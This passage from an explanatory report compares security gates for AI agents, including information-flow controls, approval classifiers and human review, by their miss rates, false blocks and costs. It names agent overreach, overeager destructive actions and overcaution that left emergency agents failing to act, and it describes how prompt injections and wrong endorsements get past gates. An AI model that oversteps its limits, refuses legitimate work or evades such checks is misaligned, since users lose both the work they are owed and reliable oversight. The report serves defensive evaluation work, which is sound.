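With o3-mini, basic information-flow control raises the share of tasks that the agent can finish alone by 11.2 points, FIDES adds another 14.6 and Prudentia another 9.0. (The paper's main text gives 9.7 and 10.7 points for the first two steps, but those are the gaps for o4-mini.) Prudentia's load with o3-mini is lower than FIDES's, 16.4 against 18.8, but the difference is within the normal variation between runs. With o4-mini the difference is much larger, at 19.2 against 36.8.

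The choice of model can reverse the ranking of FIDES and Prudentia. With GPT-4o, FIDES needs a third as many interventions as Prudentia and completes more tasks alone. With GPT-5, Prudentia needs less than a fifth as many interventions as FIDES and completes 15.6 percentage points more tasks alone. In the February 2026 preprint, Kolluri and colleagues suggest that reasoning models handle the added complexity better. If so, Prudentia's advantage may be larger with newer models, but all four models tested predate 2026 and come from OpenAI.

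The two measures can also rank agents differently. With o4-mini, FIDES has a slightly higher load than basic information-flow control, yet it completes 10.7 points more tasks without help, because it completes more tasks overall and needs interventions on fewer of them. A user who wants to leave the agent alone would therefore prefer FIDES. FIDES's load of 7.8 with GPT-4o is the lowest of its four results, partly because it fails many tasks and the load excludes failed tasks.

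With o3-mini, allowing one user approval per task cuts Prudentia's lead over the agent that asks about everything from 34.8 points to 11.7. The agent that asks about everything rises from 24.3% to 54.4%, while Prudentia rises from 59.1% to 66.1%. One approval helps this much because the tasks are short. The agent that asks about everything completes about 61 of the 97 tasks with 48.2 approvals, or roughly 0.8 per completed task. One approval would help much less on a coding job with dozens of consequential calls, and AgentDojo can't show how Prudentia would compare there.

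Kolluri and colleagues attribute Prudentia's advantage to two behaviors. When the agent can plan a task without reading untrusted data, Prudentia avoids opening that data, and its completion rate without human help is up to 25 percentage points higher than that of FIDES. When a task depends on the data, Prudentia can choose between asking a person to endorse the data and asking them to approve later calls, which reduces the human workload by a factor of up to 2.5.

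Prudentia takes longer and costs more to run. With o4-mini on banking tasks, the agent with basic information-flow control averaged 2.6 turns, FIDES 3.4 and Prudentia 7.9. Input per task was about 800 tokens with basic control, 5,400 with FIDES and 31,900 with Prudentia. Most of that input is repeated text that the provider stores and charges less for, and with GPT-4o Prudentia's average cost was only 4 to 6 cents per task. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce these costs. The extra waiting may matter more than the money to a user at a desk.

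### The browser test

Prudentia needed no interventions on WASP, where Kolluri and colleagues ran it on 48 GitLab cases and 36 Reddit cases with each of four models. The agent that asks about every consequential call needed an average of 2.9 to 3.7 approvals per task on GitLab and 1.0 to 1.7 on Reddit. Prudentia also completed more tasks in seven of the eight combinations of model and site, and the same share in the eighth.

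Completion rises for a different reason than on AgentDojo, because every WASP case contains an injection. The ordinary agent reads the injection and often loses track of its task. Prudentia sees the page's trusted buttons and text boxes, but everything users wrote is hidden in variables, so the injection doesn't distract it. A completion rate measured under attack therefore reflects both the tasks protected from the injection and the tasks that fail because of the gate, and an evaluator needs attack-free runs to separate the two effects.

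The zero approvals also follow from the choice of tasks. WASP's 84 cases contain only two user requests, to post a comment and to upvote a post, and the agent can do both without reading what anyone wrote. If the user asked it to upvote the most helpful answer, it would have to read the answers before clicking, and under the trusted-action policy that click would need an approval or an endorsement. The result shows that information-flow control can remove all approvals from tasks that don't require reading other people's text, but it doesn't show how common such tasks are.

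### One endorsement or ten approvals

When a user endorses the emailed list of ten errands instead of approving each call, HITL load counts this as one intervention, the same as approving a single payment. But the user has to read the whole list and work out what the agent will do with it.

If an attacker has added an eleventh errand, the user sees it only once under either method, either in its own approval prompt or as one line of the endorsed email, in the attacker's wording. Endorsement therefore stops the attack more often only if the user is more likely to spot that line than to refuse the call.

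Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands at first, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If these rates carry over, and a planted errand is half as easy to spot in an email as in its own prompt, a fresh user would stop 17% of attacks when asked to approve individual calls and 8.5% when asked to endorse emails. A user with ten such lists a day would see at least 100 approval prompts but only ten endorsement requests. By the end of the day, that user would stop about 5% of attacks through approvals and still about 8.5% through endorsements. These estimates are only illustrative because the testers judged shell commands, not emails.

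A wrong endorsement can also do more damage than a wrong approval, which lets only one harmful call run. Endorsing a malicious email makes the attacker's text trusted, so every later call it prompts can pass the trusted-action policy. This includes messages that send private data to new readers, because sending tools accept a trusted decision. A mistaken endorsement could therefore have almost the same effect as declaring the data free to share, an option that Prudentia leaves out.

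*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends a test that could replace Kolluri and colleagues' assumption of a perfect reviewer with a measured detection rate. The evaluator gives reviewers harmless proposals that contain a material error, measures how many they detect, and blocks the test actions before they take effect. An evaluator of endorsement could similarly add an extra errand to some of the lists. The evaluator should report the share of these errands that users catch alongside the HITL load, because halving the load is not worthwhile if users also miss far more attacks.

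A task with no interventions can still be risky. In one AgentDojo run that Kolluri and colleagues describe, the user asked for a list of appointments and a link to reset a password. Prudentia planned no consequential calls, so it opened the untrusted text without asking for endorsement and completed the task without human help. Its search for the link returned two emails, one from the company's support address and one from a suspicious AOL address. Prudentia used the first, but the policy would also have let it show the user a link from the second.

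### SPA and plans that cannot recover

False blocks do the most harm when a system can't recover from them. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) present an agent that writes its complete plan before calling any tool. The software checks the labels throughout the plan and rejects the whole plan if any call could violate the policy. Girrens and Wang don't let the agent replan after a rejection, because it could otherwise keep revising an unsafe plan until the checker accepted it. The user can't override the rejection either.

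They tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano, a small model:

| | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeding | Multi-query version: tasks completed | Multi-query version: attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without information-flow checks | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| With information-flow checks | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The completion rates come from runs without attacks. The multi-query version splits each task into several requests, so the agent has to reuse earlier results. On the original benchmark, the checks stopped about 53% of runs, typically because a plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input.

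The checks lowered the share of tasks completed on AgentDojo by 24 percentage points and stopped four of 949 attacks from succeeding. Fixing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly all the others, because text that the agent reads later can't change which tools it calls. The checks therefore added little security for the work they blocked in this test, where most attacks tried to inject instructions. They should matter more against attacks that need no planted instruction, such as an invoice on which an attacker has written an account number for the agent to pay.

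The 24-point loss also compares no human help with nearly unlimited help. If a user could approve the rejected plans, SPA might complete nearly 53% of tasks, but it would have to prompt the user for each rejection. Rejecting a plan before it starts leaves no half-finished work behind, unlike blocking a call halfway through. Girrens and Wang suggest recovering some of the lost tasks by labelling individual fields, setting separate trust requirements for each argument, or endorsing data for a limited purpose after an explicit check.

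Legitimate work can suffer even without a gate that blocks calls. In *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) added a taint-based warning to an agent's prompt. The agent then passed 56.3% of checks on benign tasks, down from 86.7%, while most attacks still succeeded.

### GAAP and stored permissions

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system that asks the user for permission whenever a call would disclose private data to someone new, then stores the answer. If a user lets an airline have her passport number, GAAP won't ask again when the agent next checks her in with that airline. If she refuses, the plan continues with the refusal as the result of the call.

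With GPT-5.6 Sol, GAAP completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as an unprotected agent. On AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks require more unexpected steps, it completed 10% fewer. In both tests, Stanley and colleagues assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so the results correspond to TCR@∞ for both agents. The comparison is fair, but it measures only the effect of GAAP's planning method, not the work a refusal would have stopped.

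The researchers tested GAAP's permissions on 20 tasks of their own, and GAAP completed two fewer than the unprotected agent. Neither failure came from labels spreading too far or from a disclosure that the user had to refuse. This is encouraging, but with only 20 tasks, the true rate of failures from these causes could be as high as 14%.

GAAP's planning method explains many of the failures on the two larger benchmarks. The agent writes instructions for later steps before it knows what earlier ones will return. In one task, apparently the same password request that Prudentia handled, the agent instructed a quarantined model to find the most recent relevant email, and the model picked the one from the AOL address. In another, the plan allowed only one attempt at a purchase, but the shop then required a one-time code and a retry. A false-positive rate would not count either failure, because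 the gate blocked nothing.

Stanley and colleagues counted requests to the user over their own 20 tasks and 80 model-written variations. Storing permissions reduced the average from 3.8 requests per task to 1.5. One task, which went from 57 requests to 7, accounts for over a fifth of the reduction. The variations also reuse the same tools and data, which favours a system that remembers answers, so a user whose tasks have little in common would see a smaller reduction.

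Conseca, a system in which a model writes the policy for each task, asked only 0.2 questions per task in the same test. But it let some attacks disclose private data, while GAAP let none succeed, so the two systems can't be ranked by question counts alone. GAAP's count also isn't directly comparable with Prudentia's HITL load, because GAAP controls only who receives private data. GAAP wouldn't ask about a payment to the wrong person if the user had already allowed that person to receive the data involved.

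Across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, GAAP cost 2.9 times as much to run as the unprotected agent and took an average of 188 seconds per task instead of 28. A stored permission also has some of the risk of an endorsement, because one decision covers calls that the user hasn't seen yet. But it covers only one kind of data going to one recipient, and the user can revoke the permission at any time, whereas a user who wrongly endorses an email trusts whatever its author wrote.

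## Choosing between gates and checking them in use

Anyone choosing between two gates has to compare both their rates of missed harmful calls and their rates of false blocks, measured with the same agent on the same tasks. A gate can get either rate to zero on its own, by stopping every call or by stopping none.

### When one gate dominates another

*SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026) defines one defence as dominating another if it is at least as good on every error measure and better on at least one. For a gate on tool calls, the natural measures are the miss rate and the false-positive rate. If two gates take similar time and money to run, the dominant one is the better choice, however serious a missed harmful call or a false block would be.

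*Shall We Approve?* includes one comparison with a dominant gate and one without:

| Where the test ran | Approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Auto mode's classifier | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Code | CAPER | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| The study's own agent software | Model that predicts a command's effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The study's own agent software | CAPER, which observes the effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

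Inside Claude Code, CAPER did better than auto mode on both measures. It falsely blocked 2 twins against auto mode's 4, which could easily be chance, but the difference in harm is much too large for that. The size of the gap depends on the test, because these tasks hide harm inside a program, the kind of harm CAPER looks for. On SABER, a benchmark from another group, harm fell only from 14.8% to 10.0%. Auto mode also ran with a substitute model as its classifier, so the result may not hold for the product.

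In the study's own software, neither approver was better at both avoiding harm and allowing safe tasks. The one that predicts effects avoided 4 more harmful outcomes in 102 dangerous tasks but blocked 62 more of the 102 safe twins, or about 15 extra false blocks for each additional harmful outcome avoided. If only one task in 1,000 were dangerous, that ratio would rise to about 15,500 to one. Few users would accept that many false blocks, though it might be reasonable for an agent that can delete a hospital's records.

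Many gates calculate a score and block calls above a threshold, so their error rates depend on where the threshold is set. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested scores of how strongly a source influenced an action. At thresholds that flagged none of the authorised actions in the test, the score caught 12 of 48 unauthorised actions with one scoring model and 18 with another. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise zero false blocks for a gate that missed 63% to 75% of unauthorised actions. To compare two such gates, an evaluator can set their thresholds to give the same false-block rate and then compare their miss rates.

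### The expected cost of a gate

When neither gate dominates, the choice depends on what each error costs. Divide the harmful calls into severity levels. For each level *i*, let *p*ᵢ be its share of all consequential calls, *m*ᵢ the share of its calls that run and *H*ᵢ the cost of one such call. Let *p* be the total share of harmful calls, *f* the false-positive rate and *B* the cost of a false block. Finally, let *a* be the share of calls that a person has to decide on and *R* the cost of each decision. The expected cost per consequential call is then:

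Σ *p*ᵢ*m*ᵢ*H*ᵢ + (1 − *p*)*fB* + *aR*

The three terms are, in order, the harm missed, weighted by severity, the legitimate work stopped, and the time people spend on approvals. The error rates *m*ᵢ and *f* have to describe final outcomes. If a gate holds a legitimate call and the user approves it, the call adds *R* but not *B*. If the user approves a harmful call, it counts as a miss.

Anthropic's classifier is a good example because its two settings trade one error for the other. The first stage alone misses 6.6% of overeager actions and falsely blocks 8.5% of legitimate calls, while both stages together miss 17% and falsely block 0.4%. With one harmful call in 1,000, the results for 100,000 calls are:

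| | Harmful calls that run | Legitimate calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 6.6 | 8,492 |
| Both stages | 17.0 | 400 |
| Effect of using the first stage alone | 10.4 fewer | 8,092 more |

If neither setting involves a person, the stricter first stage is better only when 10.4 harmful calls do more damage than 8,092 false blocks, so a harmful call must be more than about 780 times as damaging as a false block (8,092 / 10.4 = 778). In general, the break-even ratio is (1 − *p*)/*p* times the difference in false-positive rates divided by the difference in miss rates, where *p* is the share of calls that are harmful.

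If a false block causes one retry, at a cost of perhaps 10 cents, the first stage alone is better once the average harmful call costs more than $78. Deleting a colleague's branch could easily cost that much. But if a false block leaves an overnight run idle and wastes $100 of work, the threshold rises to $78,000.

The ratio is very sensitive to how common harmful calls are, and it also depends on their type:

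| Harmful calls | Break-even ratio for overeager actions | Break-even ratio for synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 77 | 210 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 780 | 2,100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7,800 | 21,000 |

The break-even ratio is also uncertain because there were only 52 overeager actions. The second stage released five or six of them, which accounts for the 10.4-point difference in miss rates. The 95% Wilson interval for that share is about 5% to 22%, so the break-even ratio at one harmful call in 1,000 could be from about 370 to 1,700.

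Both error rates also vary with the task. They were far higher on the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues used, but nobody can calculate which setting would be better for those requests without the first stage's own error rates on them.

The formula also treats every false block as equally harmful, which is only roughly true. Claude Code stops the agent after 20 denials in a session. On average, an agent would reach that limit after about 235 legitimate calls with the first stage alone, and after 5,000 with both stages. In long sessions, the first stage alone would therefore often stop the agent altogether, so its false blocks would do more harm than the retries they cause.

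### Paying for human approvals

A company could also have a person, instead of the second stage, review the calls that the first stage flags. The person would make about 8,600 decisions per 100,000 calls, and would have to refuse 89% of the flagged harmful calls to match the two stages' combined miss rate. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, although an expert with fewer prompts might do much better.

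Yan's experiment lets us estimate the burden of approvals from real decisions. People asked to approve every action saw 18 prompts and blocked 59.6% of the overreach, while people with automated review saw 10 prompts and blocked 53.9%. With seven overreach actions per person, the eight extra prompts prevented about 0.4 more of them. People asked to approve every action also refused about 0.3 more of the actions their task required. Requiring approval for everything is therefore worthwhile only if preventing one overreach action justifies about 20 extra prompts and the loss of roughly 0.75 required actions. This estimate is very rough because the difference in blocking could be due to chance.

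The automated reviewer escalated all seven overreach actions, so its own miss rate was zero, but people then approved 46.1% of them. A company that entered the reviewer's miss rate in the cost formula would wrongly conclude that no overreach had got through.

### Severity and the cost of caution

A few severe calls can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose that, of the harmful calls that only the stricter setting stops, nine in ten do as much harm as 100 false blocks and the tenth does as much as 10,000. The average is 1,090, above the break-even ratio of 780, even though a typical harmful call is far below it. An evaluator should therefore report misses by severity, since a gate that lets an agent delete ten scratch files may be preferable to one that lets it delete a single database.

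False blocks can also do serious harm. In the benchmark by Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, agents dispatch emergency services and send public alerts, so blocking a legitimate call can leave someone without an ambulance. Adding an instruction not to act when in doubt lowered attack success by at most 3.7 percentage points, but two of the three models then failed to act in every real emergency they handled. Under the harm scores that the researchers assigned, the cautious agents did more harm than the undefended ones on all three models.

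Their alternative is a gate that sends a consequential call to a person only when untrusted text matches a known attack pattern. Combined with an instruction to distrust marked text, it had the lowest cost or tied for it on every model. With GPT-5, failures to act fell from 62.5% to 37.5%, probably from 5 to 3 of only 8 emergencies. The gate only stops calls, so it cannot have caused this fall, which Yusuf and colleagues attribute to the instruction.

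Different calls can also justify different gates. A cloud engineer at the software company Gusto uses auto mode for most work but checks every call by hand when he changes production infrastructure. He weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be, which is an informal version of the expected-cost calculation.

### Combining gates built for different causes

A single miss rate can rank gates misleadingly when their designers had different causes of harm in mind. Consider an invented data-flow rule that stops all prompt-injection attacks but only 5% of the agent's own mistakes, and an invented classifier that stops 60% of attacks and 83% of mistakes:

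| Harmful calls in the test | Stopped by the data-flow rule | Stopped by the classifier | Stopped by both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% attacks, 10% mistakes | 90.5% | 62.3% | 98.3% to 98.8% |
| 10% attacks, 90% mistakes | 14.5% | 80.7% | 84.7% to 89.2% |

Which gate ranks first depends on the mix of test cases, but a combination that blocks any call flagged by either gate outperforms both. The combination's exact result depends on whether the two gates catch the same mistakes. Its false-positive rate is between the higher of the two separate rates and their sum.

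Testing the gates together replaces these ranges with a measurement. It also captures how the agent reacts, since an agent blocked by one gate may try a route that the other does not cover. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports such a test. The first check flags calls outside a plan of what the user's task needs. A reasoning model then reviews the flagged calls and can release them.

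Adding the reasoning model lowered the share of benign tasks blocked from 32.9% to 26.3% without changing the 4.1% attack success rate, but it requires extra model calls. It released only 1 of 238 flagged malicious calls. The 95% interval for the reduction in blocked tasks is 1.3 to 13.2 percentage points, so the benefit is probably real but could be slight. Both checks together still block about a quarter of benign tasks, which would be too many for most users.

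### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

Tests before release cannot settle how a gate performs in ordinary work, so developers also need to examine live sessions. One example is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from May and June 2026, which found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The model that graded the sessions used a scale from 0 to 10 for how explicitly the user had asked for the action and another for severity. Anthropic published three reference points for severity:

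- 0 is a fully reversible action within the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file.
- 7 is harm to a production system, such as deleting rows from its database.
- 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all of its source code.

The two percentages count harm at severity 7 or above. Anthropic found a gap in the same direction at every severity level it tested.

The scale only ranks harms. Leaking a company's source code, graded 10, may cost thousands of times as much as deleting a few database rows, graded 7. Anyone using these grades in the expected-cost formula first has to assign a cost to each level. Anthropic's study of a million API calls and Aljumaily and colleagues' attack tests each use their own scale, so a 7 in either isn't comparable with a 7 here.

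The comparison has four main limits:

- **Flagged sessions only.** Flagging alone could produce the whole gap, for example if the monitoring flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, and 63 in each mode contained serious harm. Publishing the share of all sessions flagged in each mode would help to rule this out.
- **Accounts that had opted in.** Anthropic examined only accounts whose owners allow it to use their data for training and analysis. Companies with strict confidentiality rules are probably under-represented, and they may have the most to lose from a leak.
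- **Grading by a model.** The announcement gives no rate of agreement between the model and human graders. In manual mode, the user had also approved individual prompts, so the result depends on whether the grader treated an approval as an explicit request.
- **Users who chose their mode.** Cautious users may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

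Session length could bias the comparison the other way. If auto mode sessions contain more calls, each session has more chances to include a harmful call, so the gap per call would be larger than the gap per session.

The later change of default made a better comparison possible. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026 but at first left it optional for Enterprise customers. An analyst could compare the change in harm on those plans with the change among Enterprise customers over the same weeks. This would greatly reduce the bias from users choosing their mode, but not remove it, because users could still switch. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, auto mode is now the starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions in recent versions regardless of plan, so the comparison group has since shrunk.

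### What denial rates show

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions had denials. The figure comes from an internal team's analysis of session transcripts since mid-May 2026, which is a narrower basis than a security evaluation. It shows that the classifier was running and that about 90% of sessions had no denial, which is useful for a team that had struggled with constant prompts.

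False blocks alone could produce this figure, so it is not evidence of accuracy. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a gate for production systems, treats allow and block rates as a way to find examples worth investigating, not as estimates of error rates. Gusto also routes calls to external tools through a separate proxy with its own checks. That proxy may stop some harmful calls before they reach auto mode, so a company without such a proxy could have a different denial rate with the same classifier.

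Two gates in *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of conversational attacks on agents, show how much a block rate leaves out:

| | Tool-Guard | PG-CHECKLIST |
|---|---|---|
| Checked calls blocked | 7.1% | 32.2% |
| Benign episodes with at least one block | 2.6% | 24.7% |
| Blocked episodes that still reached a safe outcome | 91.7% | 64.6% |

Tool-Guard blocked far fewer calls, and agents recovered from its blocks more often. Some blocks in benign episodes were correct, for instance because the agent had skipped a required confirmation, so even the second row is not a false-positive rate. Another defence in the benchmark interrupted only ten benign episodes, but all ten then failed. A log of what happened after each denial is therefore much more useful than a count of denials.

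OpenAI has published a small breakdown of this kind. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the company's internal use of Codex with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the automatic reviewer, which denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. The breakdown does not show whether the 7 denials were correct or whether any of the 713 approvals were harmful.

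### Overrides, field counts and planted calls

When a user overrides a denial, the log records a possible false block. In Codex, the user can approve a recently denied action for one retry, and the approval covers only that exact action. Trębacz and colleagues say OpenAI monitors user overrides, but they do not publish a rate.

An override rate would be an imperfect measure of false blocks. Users sometimes override correct denials, just as Yan's participants approved nearly half of the overreach that the automated reviewer had escalated. Users also have no reason to override a false block if the agent has already found another way to do the task. An evaluator can check for both problems by having someone other than the user label a random sample of denials, including those that nobody overrode.

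Independent field data is scarce. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) reports one developer's count of the commands that a home-made guard script blocked while AI agents worked on the developer's projects. The script blocked 13 of 19 recursive deletions, which remove a folder and everything in it, and all four attempted forced pushes. The 13 of 19 is not a catch rate, because the deletions were not labelled as harmful or harmless, and some may have been harmless. The script also blocked a documentation edit that only quoted a forbidden command, and the same false block happened again weeks later. One person's logs cannot support a general rate, but they can help identify which rule needs repair.

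Finding misses is harder because they are rare among the calls that a gate allows. If one call in 1,000 is harmful and the gate has the error rates of Anthropic's two stages, about one in six random samples of 1,000 allowed calls would contain a miss. Reviewing calls that the first stage flagged and the second released is more efficient, because about one in 780 of those would be harmful, compared with one in 14,000 of the calls that the first stage cleared. However, a team that reviewed only the released calls would never find the harmful calls that the first stage cleared.

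Waiting for the agent to misbehave may not work. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) ran 288 test episodes with Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. The agent proposed nothing harmful, with or without protection, so the study could not measure how well its gate worked for this agent. Planting harmful calls solves this problem, provided the test software intercepts them before they take effect. Planted calls can measure the gate's miss rate and the users' attention, but not how often the agent would propose harmful calls on its own.

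### A model report

The following report describes an imaginary gate for an office agent that reads email, manages files and pays invoices. The gate holds suspicious calls for the user's approval:

| Item | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Versions and period | Agent model, gate and policy versions, all fixed; live data from September 2026 |
| Consequential call | A call that sends data outside the company, spends money or deletes the only copy of something, whatever the gate's settings |
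| Denominator | 24,000 consequential calls in 3,000 tasks, counted as submitted to the agent's software |
| Mediation coverage | 23,400 of 24,000 (97.5%); a scheduled script made the other 600 calls without a check |
| False-positive rate | 12 of 2,000 randomly sampled legitimate calls held (0.6%, interval 0.3% to 1.0%) |
| Miss rate, agent's own mistakes | 24 of 200 harmful calls not held (12%, interval 8% to 17%); 4 of the 24 would have damaged a production system |
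| Users' decisions | Users refused 31 of 50 planted harmful calls (62%, interval 48% to 74%) |
| Attack set | 300 different prompt injections by an outside team that knew the gate's rules, one run each; none used for tuning |
| Baseline without the gate | 54 of 300 attacks succeeded (18%, interval 14% to 23%) |
| With the gate, if users refuse every held attack | 6 of 300 succeeded (2%, interval 0.9% to 4.3%); all 6 put false statements into reports that the user had requested |
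| Completion without attacks | 205 of 250 tasks without the gate (82.0%); with it, 193 without human help (77.2%) and 203 with unlimited approvals (81.2%) |
| Interventions | 12 approvals across the 203 completed tasks |

All intervals are 95% Wilson intervals. The report lists the miss rate for mistakes separately from the attack results and gives completion at two levels of human help. It also separates the gate's decisions from the users', which changes the conclusion about security. If users refuse only 62% of the 48 attacks the gate held, about 18 would still go through. Attack success would be about 8%, and the security gain would be 10 percentage points instead of 16.

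The company can also use these figures to decide what to fix first. Suppose that one consequential call in 1,000 is a harmful mistake, or 24 in the month, and that mistakes are equally common in checked and unchecked calls. About 0.6 of them would bypass the gate, the gate would miss 2.8, and users would approve another 7.8, so about 11 would run. A perfect detector would reduce this only to about 9.5, because users would still approve the same share of the harmful calls it flagged, while clearer prompts that halved users' mistaken approvals would reduce it to about 7.
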